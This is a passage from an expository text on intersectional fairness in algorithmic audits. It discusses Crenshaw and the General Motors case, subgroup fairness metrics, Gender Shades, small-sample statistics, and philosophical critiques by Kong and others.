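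Narayanan concedes that the claim "is hard to test empirically", and that fairness audits may neither reduce injustice nor make it worse. A proper test would compare places that adopted audits with similar places that did not, then follow hiring or bail outcomes over many years. Few places have adopted audits, and those that have, like New York, may also be more inclined to regulate employers in other ways, which would make it hard to isolate the effect of the audits. Amsterdam's experience does not settle the matter either. Measurement stopped the city from adopting a flawed model, but the city went back to having caseworkers decide whom to investigate, and the council's objection to treating applicants as suspects also applies to the caseworkers' investigations.

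## Intersectionality as a comparison of subgroups

An auditor who compares women with men, and then Black applicants with white applicants, can miss a harm that falls only on Black women. New York's audit law therefore requires an impact ratio for every combination of sex and race. The reasoning for these comparisons comes from a lawsuit against General Motors and a legal scholar's account of why it failed.

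### The General Motors case

In 1976 a federal court in Missouri rejected a discrimination claim that five Black women brought against General Motors. The company had hired no Black women before 1964. During a recession in the early 1970s, it laid people off by seniority, newest first, and all the Black women it had hired after 1970 lost their jobs. The plaintiffs argued that the seniority rule carried the earlier discrimination forward.

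The court looked at sex and race separately. It found no sex discrimination because General Motors had employed women before 1964, although those women were white. It dismissed the race claim and suggested that the plaintiffs join an existing race discrimination suit against the company. It would not let the plaintiffs sue as Black women because it feared creating new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination".

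The separate comparisons can miss a disparity that affects one subgroup. Suppose a plant employs 400 white women and 20 Black women, and lays off all the Black women and none of the white women. It has laid off about 5% of its women. If it has also laid off the same share of its men, a comparison by sex will show no disparity.

Kimberlé Crenshaw analysed the case in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989), which introduced the term "intersectionality". She argued that courts modelled sex discrimination on white women's experience and race discrimination on Black men's, so the law protected Black women only where their experience matched one or the other. In Black feminist thought, the term came to mean the analysis of how systems of oppression such as racism and sexism jointly shape people's lives.

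Comparing subgroups would have revealed the pattern of layoffs at General Motors but not explained it, because the seniority rule treated everyone alike and the cause was whom the company had refused to hire a decade earlier. Most technical work has taken up the comparison, though slowly, and left the explanation aside. In *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022) found that only seven of 26 widely cited papers proposing fairness algorithms reported results for more than one kind of attribute, such as race and sex together. They add that two of the best-known papers on fairness for combined groups never use the word "intersectionality".

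### Measures for combined groups

One of those two, *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* by Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), contains an example that later papers often repeat. In it, half of a population is Black and half is white, half of each race are men, and a program accepts every Black man and every white woman and nobody else.

| Share accepted | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
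| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The program satisfies demographic parity by race and by sex, but treats the four groups formed by combining race and sex as unequally as possible. Subgroup fairness requires a statistical measure to be equal across such combined groups.

An auditor cannot demand parity for every conceivable group. Any program that makes mistakes has an error rate of 100% for the group of people it gets wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only groups that a fairly simple rule can pick out from protected attributes. For demographic parity, their measure of each group is

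group's share of the population × |overall acceptance rate − group's acceptance rate|

and a program passes if this is no more than some small number γ for every group. For Black women in the table, it is 0.25 × |0.5 − 0| = 0.125. The first term lets the auditor ignore very small groups, whose acceptance rates are hard to estimate. With that term included, a large enough dataset gives reliable estimates for all the groups at once.

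Finding the worst-treated group can still take a very long time. Kearns and colleagues prove that the search is about as hard as finding a simple rule that predicts the model's decisions from protected attributes alone, because such a rule also describes a group that the model treats differently. Under standard assumptions about which problems are hard, no method can always do this quickly, but ordinary learning algorithms often do it well enough. Kearns and colleagues used them to set up a kind of game, in which one algorithm adjusts the model to reduce errors and another searches for the group with the most unusual false positive rate. On a dataset about crime in US communities, with 18 protected attributes, this produced models that made useful predictions and were roughly fair to every group the second algorithm could describe.

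Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, object that the size term discounts the minorities that intersectionality is supposed to be about. In their example, a program accepts 80% of a majority and 10% of a minority. The measure is 0.147 if the minority makes up 30% of the population but only about 0.007 if it makes up 1%, though the program treats the minority no better.

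Their own measure, which they call differential fairness, compares groups by ratio and ignores their size. A program satisfies it at level ε if, for every pair of groups i and j and every decision y,

e^(−ε) ≤ P(Ŷ = y | group i) / P(Ŷ = y | group j) ≤ e^ε

Equal rates give ε = 0, and a ratio of four-fifths gives ε = 0.22. The engineering firm's program picks 20% of men and 12% of women, so its ε is 0.51. The program that accepts only Black men and white women has no finite ε, because two of its acceptance rates are zero.

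The formula covers rejections as well as acceptances, which can change the result considerably. Foulds and colleagues give an example of a university whose admission rates range from 69% to 93% across four groups defined by race and gender. The lowest admission rate is 74% of the highest, not far below the four-fifths threshold. But the university rejects 31% of one group and 7% of another, a ratio of about 4.5, so ε is 1.51.

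A program that satisfies the ratio measure for combined groups also satisfies it for women, for Black people and for any other group that leaves some attributes out. The acceptance rate for women is an average of the rates for Black women, white women and so on, so it must lie between the lowest and highest of these. An auditor therefore needs to check only the groups that specify every attribute. With ten yes-or-no attributes, there are 1,024 of these, compared with 59,048 groups that specify at least one. A program that satisfies the measure for women and for Black people can still fail it for combined groups, as the two-by-two table shows.

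The two measures can lead to quite different conclusions. Foulds and colleagues trained models on ProPublica's COMPAS data with a penalty for one measure or the other. The penalty for the size-weighted measure reduced it from 0.062 to 0.017, but one group was still about 2.3 times as likely as another to receive a particular decision, compared with 2.5 times before. The penalty for the ratio measure, which protects the smaller groups, brought this down to 1.2 times. Either penalty lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point. On census data, the ratio fell only from about 8 times to 5.

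Foulds and colleagues discuss social structure more than most technical authors do. Like other defenders of demographic parity, they see unequal base rates as part of the problem, and blame racism, poverty and mass incarceration for many of the differences. They acknowledge that their measure, like other parity measures, cannot show whether discrimination caused a gap. They offer a "more politically conservative" version for anyone who doubts that oppression explains the gaps, which subtracts the ε already present in the data and counts only what the program adds. Whether an auditor accepts the structural explanation affects which version they pick, but neither version tests that explanation.

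A simpler measure, much like New York's impact ratio, divides the lowest group's rate by the highest. *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (Ghosh, Genuit and Reagan, 2021) applies it to a model that predicts who will pass the bar exam. Among people who passed, the model had wrongly predicted failure for 0.6% of women and 1.7% of men. Although the rate was lower for women overall, it was higher for Black women (3.9%) than for white men (1.5%). The lowest rate was 0.2%, for Asian women, and the highest was 6.5%, for Black men, giving a ratio of 0.04.

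Measures like this depend only on the best-off and worst-off groups. Wang and colleagues looked at the order of all the groups instead, using models trained on US census data for tasks such as predicting income. The groups that had the good outcome most often in the data were usually also those whose good outcomes the model predicted most reliably. This remained true after training with fairness constraints, so a smaller gap between top and bottom can leave the existing hierarchy in place.

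### Faces and résumés

The best-known study of combined groups, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), tested face analysis software sold in 2017 by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The programs guessed whether a photograph showed a man or a woman. Buolamwini and Gebru found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one standard set of test photographs and 86.2% of another. They built a more balanced set from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and a dermatologist classified each person's skin type.

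| Error rate | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |

*Gender Shades* describes these figures as one minus the positive predictive value, which would make them the share of wrong answers among faces given a particular label. The paper's totals fit a simpler measure, the share of each group's faces that the program got wrong. Microsoft's overall error rate was 6.3%, but its program did much worse on darker women.

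Buolamwini and Gebru considered whether poor photographs could explain the result, since the European portraits were mostly sharper than the African ones. The South African portraits were good quality and included people of many skin types. Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of the darker women in these portraits and made no errors for men or lighter women.

The table also shows an interaction effect, the part of a combined effect that is left after the separate effects are added. Compared with its error rate for lighter men, Microsoft's error rate was 1.7 points higher for lighter women and 6.0 points higher for darker men. If the two differences added up, the error rate for darker women would be 7.7%. It was 20.8%, so the interaction effect is 13.1 points. The same calculation gives 15.9 points for IBM and 28.6 for Face++. Face++ did about equally well on darker and lighter men, so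 a test of men alone would have found no problem with skin colour.

The companies improved their programs quickly. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% at Microsoft, 4.1% at Face++ and 17.0% at IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not tested, had rates of 31.4% and 22.5%. Public criticism probably explains part of the difference, though two companies are a small comparison group. IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition in 2020, citing mass surveillance and racial profiling. Equal error rates would not have resolved either concern.

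In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five models score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, but gave Black men lower scores than comparable candidates. At a given cut-off, these differences could change a candidate's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points. An audit by race alone would have averaged Black men's scores with Black women's and understated the penalty. Newer models have since replaced all five, so the study is better evidence for auditing race and gender in combination than for how any current model behaves.

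### More groups than people

If race and sex were each recorded as one of two values, they would define four groups, one of which would be Black women. In general, n yes-or-no attributes define 2ⁿ groups, so ten attributes define 1,024 groups and thirty define more than a billion. With thirty attributes, even a dataset that included everyone on Earth would average about eight people per group.

Realistic audits reach this difficulty much sooner. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) describes a European audit with three yes-or-no attributes, three gender categories, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities, which makes 2,592 groups even without age. *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018) reports group sizes in a census dataset that fairness researchers often use. The smaller gender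 group had 9,216 people. Dividing by nationality as well reduced the smallest group to 963, and adding race reduced it to five.

Suppose that 25 of the engineering firm's applicants are Black women and the program picks three of them, which is 12%. Himmelreich and colleagues use a standard formula for a 90% confidence interval, where m is the observed rate and n is the number of people:

m ± 1.64 × √(m(1 − m)/n) = 0.12 ± 1.64 × √(0.12 × 0.88/25) ≈ 0.12 ± 0.11

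The interval runs from about 1% to 23%, so the program's underlying selection rate for Black women could be close to zero or higher than the 20% for men. If the program had picked 300 of 2,500 Black women, the interval would be 11% to 13%.

Himmelreich and colleagues think the size-weighted measure deals with this problem in the wrong way. If γ is 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the population has no protection, because even the largest possible gap cannot exceed the limit. The measure can also discourage developers from collecting data. If a model is right 85% of the time overall but 15% of the time for a minority that makes up 1% of the data, the weighted gap is 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007. If the developers collect more data until the minority makes up 20%, and the model does not improve, the weighted gap rises to 0.14. An auditor could avoid discouraging data collection by using the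 group's share of the real population instead of its share of the dataset, but very small groups would still have no protection.

Instead, they propose testing whether a model meets a minimum standard for every group, such as 70% accuracy. Their "optimist" assumes that the model is good enough until the data show otherwise, and fails it only if some group's entire confidence interval is below 70%. Their "pessimist" assumes the opposite, and passes the model only if every group's entire interval is above 70%.

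Suppose the model is right for 16 people in a group of 25, or 64%. The interval runs from 48% to 80%, so the optimist passes the model for this group and the pessimist does not. If the model were right for 640 people in a group of 1,000, the interval would be 62% to 66%, and both would fail it. Under the optimist's test, developers might be tempted to avoid collecting data that could show that their model is inadequate. Himmelreich and colleagues checked for this by repeatedly training models on growing shares of 18 public datasets. The optimist's measure tended to rise as the data grew, because the models got better.

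These tests hold small and large groups to the same standard, but a model that is 71% accurate for Black women and 99% accurate for white men could pass both, because each group has "enough" accuracy. Himmelreich and colleagues accept this and argue for sufficiency as a conception of fairness, but that will not satisfy someone who objects to the gap. Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If a model's true accuracy were exactly 70% in all 2,592 groups, a test with a 5% error rate would wrongly fail it in about 130 of them. Himmelreich and colleagues discuss corrections for this and present their proposal as an illustration.

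The interval formula is also least reliable for the smallest groups. If a model is right for all five people in a group, m is 1 and the formula gives a margin of error of zero, so the pessimist would be certain that the model is perfectly accurate for that group.

Ferrara uses hypothesis tests, rather than a fixed threshold, and chooses the test according to the size of the group. For large groups, the thesis uses a Wald test, which divides a gap by its standard error, the typical amount by which chance would move it. With a thousand men and a thousand women, the firm's gap of 8 points is about 4.9 standard errors, so chance is a poor explanation. With a thousand men and 25 Black women, the same gap would be only 1.2 standard errors, which chance could plausibly produce.

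For small groups, Ferrara uses Bayesian inference, which starts from a range of plausible rates and revises it as data come in. In the earlier example, the model was right for all five people. If every level of accuracy was equally plausible beforehand, there is now a 95% chance that the true accuracy is above 61%, which is a much more sensible conclusion than certainty that the model is always right.

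Disparities too small for the test to detect fall into what Ferrara calls a "no-power zone". If the firm had five applicants from some group, a program that picked 20% of such applicants would reject all five about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so picking none would look bad but could easily be chance. An auditor who reports "no significant disparity" here has learned almost nothing about whether the program disadvantages the group.

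Another response is to borrow information from larger groups. In the Bayesian paper by Foulds and colleagues, one model predicts a group's rate by combining separate effects for each attribute, then adjusts that prediction if the group has enough data. If a dataset includes few Black women, the estimate for them comes mostly from the patterns for women and for Black people. This makes the estimates steadier, but it assumes that Black women's treatment follows from those two patterns unless there is plenty of evidence against it. The General Motors court made a similar assumption. The method may still be the best one available for a group of five, but an auditor should not use its results as evidence that no interaction exists.

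### Additive harm and interaction

When an auditor with enough data finds a gap between subgroups, it could come from separate disadvantages of race and sex that add up, or from a disadvantage that arises only when the two are combined. Kanubala and Valera (2025), in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, tested whether existing measures respond to the second kind, which they consider the distinctive concern of intersectionality.

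They invented a lender and simulated five datasets of 10,000 people each. Every person had one of two genders and one of two races, with equal probability, along with an education level, income, savings and loan request. The first dataset had no bias. In the others, loan decisions depended directly on gender alone, on gender and race separately, only on the combination of the two, or on all of these. They computed four measures of the decisions, including the size-weighted measure and the ratio of the lowest rate to the highest.

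The scores were higher for the dataset with separate effects (additive bias) than for the one with only a combined effect (interaction), and highest for the dataset with both. Kanubala and Valera also trained a model on each dataset and found a similar pattern in the models' predictions. In a further test, the scores rose steadily as either kind of bias got stronger. They concluded that the measures respond more to additive bias than to interaction, so audits could underestimate intersectional discrimination.

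The experiment only weakly supports the first part of this conclusion. Kanubala and Valera define purely intersectional discrimination as an interaction effect with no average effect of race or of gender. But their dataset for this case shifts the decisions for one of four equal groups. If the shift is d, the average for one gender changes by d/2 and the average for the other does not change, so gender has an average effect of d/2, and so does race. Unless effects that run through education or income cancel this out, the dataset contains what they call compounded discrimination. By contrast, the program that accepts only Black men and white women meets their definition.

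The strength of the bias also varies between the datasets. The largest difference between any two groups' coefficients is 2.00 in the interaction-only data and 1.75 in the additive data, but the additive data had higher scores. The dataset with an effect of gender alone also has a difference of 2.00, and its scores were lower than both. Something else in the simulation must therefore affect the scores, perhaps the influence of race and gender on income. Kanubala and Valera also rescaled each measure so that its lowest score across the five datasets became 0 and its highest became 1. A score near zero for the unbiased dataset therefore shows only that it scored lowest, not that it had no bias by that measure.

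A fairer comparison would keep the gap between the best-treated and worst-treated groups the same. For example, two lenders might each have applicants who fall into four groups of equal size.

| | Lender with additive bias | Lender with bias against one group |
|---|---|---|
| White men approved | 60% | 60% |
| White women approved | 50% | 60% |
| Black men approved | 50% | 60% |
| Black women approved | 40% | 40% |
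| Lowest rate / highest rate | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Highest size-weighted gap | 0.025 | 0.0375 |
| Interaction effect | 0 points | −20 points |

The ratio is the same for both lenders, and the size-weighted measure is higher for the lender with the interaction, so these measures have no general tendency to favour additive bias. The equal ratios confirm Kanubala and Valera's point that a single score cannot show which kind of bias an auditor has found. But the auditor already has the four approval rates and can calculate the interaction effect from them (40 − 60 − 60 + 60 = −20 for the second lender).

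Their definition also seems too narrow for the law it is meant to capture. One of their examples is David Parris, a lecturer at Trinity College Dublin. The college's pension scheme paid a survivor's pension only if the employee had married or entered a civil partnership before turning 60. Ireland did not recognise same-sex partnerships until 2011, when Parris was already over 60, so gay employees of his generation could not meet the condition. The European Court of Justice ruled against him in 2016. It found no discrimination by age or by sexual orientation, and held that the two grounds combined could not amount to discrimination if neither did alone.

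Parris's case does not fit the definition, although it looks like a clear example of intersectional harm. If older gay employees are the only people who lose the pension, then gay employees as a whole receive it less often than straight ones, and sexual orientation has an average effect. To remove the average effects, the scheme would also have to exclude another group, such as younger straight employees. The General Motors case does not fit either, because a plant that laid off only its Black women would have laid off a larger share of women than of men.

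The size and even the direction of an interaction can depend on whether the separate effects are added or multiplied. IBM's error rate for darker women was 15.9 percentage points higher than adding the effects of skin type and gender would predict. But compared with lighter men, its error rate was about 24 times as high for lighter women and 40 times as high for darker men. Multiplying these ratios would predict an error rate well over 100% for darker women, so on that scale the actual 34.7% is lower than expected. Crenshaw does not say in her article whether to add or multiply the effects.

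Crenshaw's argument covers more than interactions. She wrote that Black women sometimes face discrimination much as white women do, sometimes much as Black men do, often through the combined effects of race and sex discrimination, and sometimes specifically as Black women. If an employer penalised women and Black people separately, it would penalise Black women twice. The interaction effect would be zero, but Crenshaw's account would still cover this case.

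## What attribute categories leave out

Crenshaw's 1989 article was mainly about what courts would accept as discrimination. Her 1991 study of domestic violence described women of colour who faced obstacles from several institutions at once, often without anyone deciding to treat them worse. A dataset can record such a woman's race and sex, but usually contains little about those institutions. Some philosophers and computer scientists think subgroup fairness therefore misses most of what intersectionality is about.

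### Shelters in Los Angeles

In *Mapping the Margins*, Crenshaw (1991) describes a brief field study of shelters for battered women in minority communities in Los Angeles. Many of the women who came to escape violence were also poor or out of work and had children to look after. One shelter provider said that nearly 85% of her clients went back to the men who had beaten them, largely because the women could not find jobs or housing. Crenshaw attributes their poverty and childcare responsibilities mostly to gender and class. Racial discrimination by landlords and employers made both problems worse, and high unemployment among people of colour left friends and relatives less able to take the women in.

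Immigration law was another obstacle. Someone who came to the United States to marry a citizen or permanent resident had to stay married for two years before applying for permanent residence, and both spouses had to sign the application. A woman who left a violent husband before then risked deportation. In 1990 Congress created a waiver for victims of domestic violence, who could support their claims with reports from the police, doctors, psychologists or social service agencies. The waiver was open to all immigrant wives, but some could not use a telephone in private and had no contact with any of these professionals. Some shelters also had no bilingual staff and so turned away women who spoke no English.

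Crenshaw concludes that intersectional subordination "need not be intentionally produced". It often arises when a new rule burdens people who are already vulnerable because of other arrangements.

A comparison of subgroups could easily miss the problem with the waiver. Suppose 100 women in each of two groups qualify for it, but only 60 in the first group and 20 in the second can obtain the documents. If only the women with documents apply, and officials approve them all, the approval rate is 100% in both groups. But the waiver protects 60% of the first group and 20% of the second. A statistician could find this gap by counting every woman who qualified, although the women who never applied are the hardest to count. To explain the gap, the statistician would also have to learn about the documents, the telephones and the interpreters.

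### Two attributes or a position

A dataset might describe a Black woman in one of these shelters with two entries, one for race and one for sex. A description of her position under racism and sexism would include the landlords who refuse her, the employers who pay her too little to live alone with her children, and the relatives who have no room. It would also include how funders treat the services she relies on. Crenshaw found that funders expected rape crisis centres to spend much of their money on accompanying victims to court, although the justice system was less likely to pursue cases for women of colour. Counsellors in minority communities spent hours finding housing for their clients. Funders classed this work as "information and referral" and paid poorly for it.

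The two entries would stay the same even if landlords stopped discriminating and the woman's position changed as a result. They could also describe a woman in Brazil or South Africa who dealt with quite different laws and employers.

Collins and Bilge (2020), in *Intersectionality Revisited*, the closing chapter of their book *Intersectionality*, take systems of power as the thing to analyse. On their account, categories such as race and gender get their meaning from racism and sexism, and these systems also shape each other, so that there is no "pure" racism to study apart from the rest. They suggest looking for power in four domains:

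- the structural domain, meaning institutions such as governments and large organisations
- the cultural domain of ideas and media
- the disciplinary domain, in which people reward and punish one another in everyday life
- the interpersonal domain, where power affects individual identities

In Crenshaw's study, the marriage rules belong to the structural domain, and a husband's threat to report his wife to immigration officials is closer to the interpersonal one. Collins and Bilge say that the domains overlap in practice and that no one domain is always the most important.

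Collins and Bilge object when scholars write "race" and "gender" in place of "racism" and "sexism", because the shorter words drop the reference to an unjust system. "Class", for example, can be reduced to a measure of income, which leaves out who employs whom. The objection is fair, but the shorter words let an auditor count applicants by race before anyone has agreed that racism explains the result. An analysis that starts from racism has already assumed part of the answer. Collins and Bilge themselves warn that social inequality and social injustice are not the same thing.

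### Why the photographs were missing

In *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, the philosopher Youjin Kong (2022) makes the most direct case against subgroup fairness. She calls the view that intersectional fairness is just subgroup fairness "PA", for parity and attributes. She argues that this view draws attention away from oppression and has no good way to decide which groups count, and that parity is not what fairness requires.

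Kong's main example for the claim about oppression is the face analysis software that made most of its mistakes on darker-skinned women. The programs had learned from datasets with few such faces. To explain this gap, Kong suggests that the workers who collected the images may have thought of white people and men as typical humans. Most of the engineers were white men who had never studied the history of racial bias, so they would have struggled to notice the gap. The image workers were also badly paid and could lose their place on the platform if they departed from instructions. Most of these people were only doing their jobs, much like the renters and developers in Young's story about housing. Kong thinks PA wrongly implies that software developers could remove the bias by defining finer groups.

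Microsoft's later progress counts against part of this argument. After *Gender Shades*, the company greatly reduced its software's errors on darker-skinned women in about a year, without first reforming the labour market for image workers. Kong also offers her account of the workers' assumptions as a possibility, without evidence about how any particular dataset became so unbalanced.

But Kong could reply that the same conditions will produce the next unbalanced dataset, and that somebody will have to discover the harm again each time. *Gender Shades* needed its own test set to find the harm. That seems a good reason to study how companies collect data, but a weaker reason to think that subgroup comparisons distract people from doing so, since here the comparison drew attention to the datasets.

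Kong wants researchers to examine identity "in its relationship to power", but she does not want them to give up the language of attributes. She calls parity among subgroups a step forward.

### Where to stop dividing

Kong's second argument starts with a company that trains a hiring program on 25 years of applications to predict who will stay at least four years and win at least one promotion. The program favours white men and scores Asian women lower because the company rarely promoted the Asian women it employed and many of them left. Under PA, the company should equalise hiring rates across groups defined by race and gender.

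Now suppose the program also favours Asian men who hold work visas and attended East Coast universities over Asian men who are US citizens and attended West Coast ones. If the company decides to protect the second group too, it will have to consider age, disability, first language and so on, until most groups contain one person or nobody. Parity would then require every applicant to have the same chance of a job. Only a lottery could achieve that, and it would not specifically help Asian women.

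If the company says no, it needs a reason to stop. Kearns and colleagues restrict their measure to groups that a simple rule can describe and that are large enough to measure. Kong answers that a group may be small in the data because of the oppression an audit should detect. She thinks any stopping point can be criticized as arbitrary, the same objection these researchers had raised to audits that looked only at race or only at gender.

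Kong also describes a group missing from a system's categories. Sasha Costanza-Chock, a nonbinary design scholar, has written about airport body scanners. The operator must press a button for "male" or "female", and the scanner compares the passenger's body with a standard for that sex. Costanza-Chock's body differs from both standards, so either button sets off an alarm. An auditor could not compare false alarm rates for nonbinary passengers, because the system has no such category. Someone would first have to recognise that the category matters, and Kong argues that whether it does is a political question that no test of statistical significance can answer.

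The scanner example is stronger than the general dilemma because it describes a real harm that an audit of the recorded attributes would miss, however large the sample. The dilemma depends on the assumption that a stopping point is arbitrary if someone could criticise it. A doctor who tests for the five most likely causes of a fever could have tested for a sixth, but the choice of five is not arbitrary if the doctor has reasons for it and will order more tests if all five come back negative.

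One reason to stop at a particular set of attributes is that the law protects those and not others. Kong considers this in a note and replies that legal protection can come late. Protection for sexual orientation and gender identity is fairly recent, and an auditor who had followed the legal list a few decades ago would have ignored both. The legal list should therefore not be the only guide, though it could still be a sensible minimum.

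### Answers to the regress

Philosophers were arguing about this regress before computer scientists encountered it. *Intersectional Feminist Theory as a Non-Ideal Theory* (Kong, 2022) discusses two critics. Nancy Ehrenreich worried that identity groups would keep splitting until only individuals remained, and that no movement could serve the conflicting interests of all the subgroups. Naomi Zack thought that intersectionality gave each combination of race and class its own kind of womanhood, which allowed white feminists to treat the problems of women of colour as somebody else's.

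Kong replies that both critics treat identity as fixed. She borrows the philosopher Elizabeth Spelman's comparison of this view to a necklace of plastic beads that snap together. On this view, "Asian" is the same bead whoever wears it, and adding it to "woman" produces a separate kind of necklace. Kong argues that what it means to be Asian in the United States changes with circumstances, such as the rise in anti-Asian racism during the COVID-19 pandemic, and that Asian women also change it when they form alliances with Black women. If the categories are not fixed, combining them need not split women into separate groups.

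This may answer the worry that intersectionality makes a women's movement impossible, but it does not help someone decide which columns to include in an audit. If anything, it makes the decision harder, because the meaning of each column can change from one year's data to the next.

Gasdaglis and Madva, in *Intersectionality as a Regulative Ideal*, accept that the regress is a problem for anyone who treats intersectionality as a thesis, whether about the nature of oppression, the law or social science. They propose treating it instead as a guiding principle for inquiry. Such a principle sets a goal that may never be fully reached, as when a historian tries to take account of all the relevant evidence. *Reinvigorating Intersectionality as a Provisional Concept* similarly argues that intersectionality anticipates goals that it does not yet deliver. Crenshaw called it a provisional concept in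 1991. She also recommended the legal scholar Mari Matsuda's method of "asking the other question", in which an investigator who sees what looks like a problem of gender, for example, asks where the racism in it might be.

Another reply is that finer groups do not make the broader ones invalid. Lawford-Smith and Phelan (2021), in *The Metaphysics of Intersectionality Revisited*, are sceptical of the demand that feminism must always be intersectional. They argue that if the oppression of Black women is more than the sum of racism and sexism, nobody can infer it from facts about Black people and facts about women. But nobody can infer those broader facts from facts about Black women either, so a complete account needs both the single and the combined categories. If this is right, an auditor can correctly conclude that a lender treats women badly before examining every group of women, even if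 the harm differs between groups.

Lawford-Smith and Phelan also ask how often oppression is more than the sum of its parts. They accept one example from the documentary *On the Record*, in which several Black women who accuse a Black man of sexual assault say they hesitated to speak because they feared strengthening a racist stereotype about Black men. White women with white attackers do not face that conflict.

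Lawford-Smith and Phelan are less persuaded by an example from Crenshaw's 1989 article. Poverty forced Black women to work outside the home more often than white women, and society then judged them by a standard of delicate femininity that such work ruled out. They say that racism caused the poverty, that the poverty "interacts with" sexism, and that the result is exactly the sum of the two. This is hard to follow, because if the harm of the sexist standard depends on the poverty that racism caused, the effects do not simply add up. But they are right that writers about intersectionality rarely say how to tell a sum of effects from something more.

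### Does oppression supply a stopping rule?

In her hiring example, Kong asks whether the West Coast men's low success might be a coincidence, while the Asian women's is due to discrimination. This suggests that an auditor could protect a group when there is evidence that some form of oppression caused its disadvantage. This is better than choosing groups by size alone, because it gives the company a reason to check small groups such as disabled Black women and to leave out people whose surnames have an even number of letters.

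Counting systems of oppression instead of attributes does not end the division, however. The passage Kong quotes from Gasdaglis and Madva to state the regress is itself about kinds of oppression. Racism affects Black men and Black women differently, it affects rich and poor Black women differently, and so on. A university's name can also matter, for instance if recruiters use it to judge applicants' social class. The company would have to investigate how it promoted people to find out whether the West Coast men suffered from coincidence or from something worse.

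An auditor who considers oppression can therefore judge which groups are relevant and put them in a reasonable order. How many groups to compare then depends on practical matters, such as the severity of the harm, the amount of data and the cost of another comparison. A county might accept a rough check of its library recommendations but demand a far more detailed one of its bail decisions. People can disagree about these judgements, but auditors make the same ones when they decide how large a sample to collect.

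### Thirty white men and three Black women

Kong's third argument is that equal admission rates can still be unfair. Suppose that 30 white men and 3 Black women apply to a graduate programme in philosophy, and an algorithm admits 10 of the men and 1 of the women. Both groups are admitted at the same rate, so the algorithm is fair under PA. Kong disagrees, because the result reproduces the shortage of Black women in the subject. In a 2018 survey, Black people made up 1.1% of those with philosophy doctorates in the United States, compared with 8.8% of those with any doctorate and 13.4% of the population. By a 2016 estimate, only about 40 Black women had ever earned a philosophy doctorate. Kong thinks the algorithm might need to admit two of the three Black women, or even all of them, to be fair.

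If the programme keeps its 11 places, the cost to the white applicants is small.

| | Black women admitted | White men admitted | Black women's share of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rates | 1 of 3 (33%) | 10 of 30 (33%) | 9% |
| Two Black women | 2 of 3 (67%) | 9 of 30 (30%) | 18% |
| All three | 3 of 3 (100%) | 8 of 30 (27%) | 27% |

In the example, Black women are 9% of the applicants and 9% of the class, because equal rates preserve any imbalance among the applicants. Parity therefore cannot correct for people who were discouraged from applying. Kong gives plausible reasons why this happens, such as departments that do not take Black feminist thought seriously and the lack of Black women professors.

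It is less clear that Kong's alternative is fairer. She does not explain how a department should choose between two and three, whereas parity at least gives it a target. A rejected white applicant who grew up poor could ask why he should make up for conditions he did not create. Kong answers that he still had the advantage of not facing what the Black applicants faced, but that would not persuade everyone who thinks admissions should depend on individual merit. Such a policy would also face serious legal trouble in the United States, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2023 against the use of race in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina.

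The remedy also still distributes places, although Kong uses the example to introduce Young's criticism of theories that treat justice as distribution. Admitting three Black women would not give them a mentor or change what the department thinks is worth studying. Cases where nobody is allocating anything better support Kong's argument that fairness is more than distribution. She cites the scholar Safiya Noble, whose Google search for "black girls" returned mostly pornography, which was degrading even though there was no job or loan to share out equally.

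Kong calls correcting disparities "weak" fairness. "Strong" fairness would use algorithms to oppose oppression, for example by turning a score that predicts reoffending into a tool for offering people help. She grants that computer scientists cannot be solely responsible for ending oppression. The distinction helps describe what different projects are trying to do, but a project that achieves weak fairness can be worth having even if it doesn't attempt the strong kind.

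### What thirty papers took from intersectionality

Kong describes PA as the dominant view based on a few well-known papers. Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues (2023) reviewed a larger set in *Factoring the Matrix of Domination*. They searched Google Scholar for "intersectionality machine learning", found 75 relevant papers, and kept the 30 that had appeared in AI conferences, journals and books.

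They judged the papers against six tenets from Collins and Bilge: social inequality, social power, social context, relationality (the connections between groups or structures that people usually treat as separate), complexity and social justice. They wrote three or four questions for each tenet, such as "Do the authors mention power?" A paper counted as dealing with a tenet if it answered at least one question.

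| Tenet | Share of the 30 papers that dealt with it |
|---|---|
| Complexity | 97% |
| Social inequality | 83% |
| Social justice | 83% |
| Relationality | 60% |
| Social context | 57% |
| Social power | 53% |

The share of papers that addressed the tenet of relationality fell from 60% to 7% when Ovalle and colleagues counted only those that answered at least three questions about it. Most of the papers treated intersectionality as subgroup fairness. In an extreme case, Mougán and colleagues combined the columns for ethnicity and marital status into one called "EthnicMarital" and described it as a variable for intersectional fairness.

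Of the papers that cited writing on intersectionality from outside computer science, 64% dealt with power, compared with 25% of the others. Similarly, three of the ten papers that traced bias only to data or models discussed their social context, compared with eight of the eleven that traced it to social systems. These figures are weak evidence of cause and effect, because researchers who already care about power will probably both cite that literature and write about the subject.

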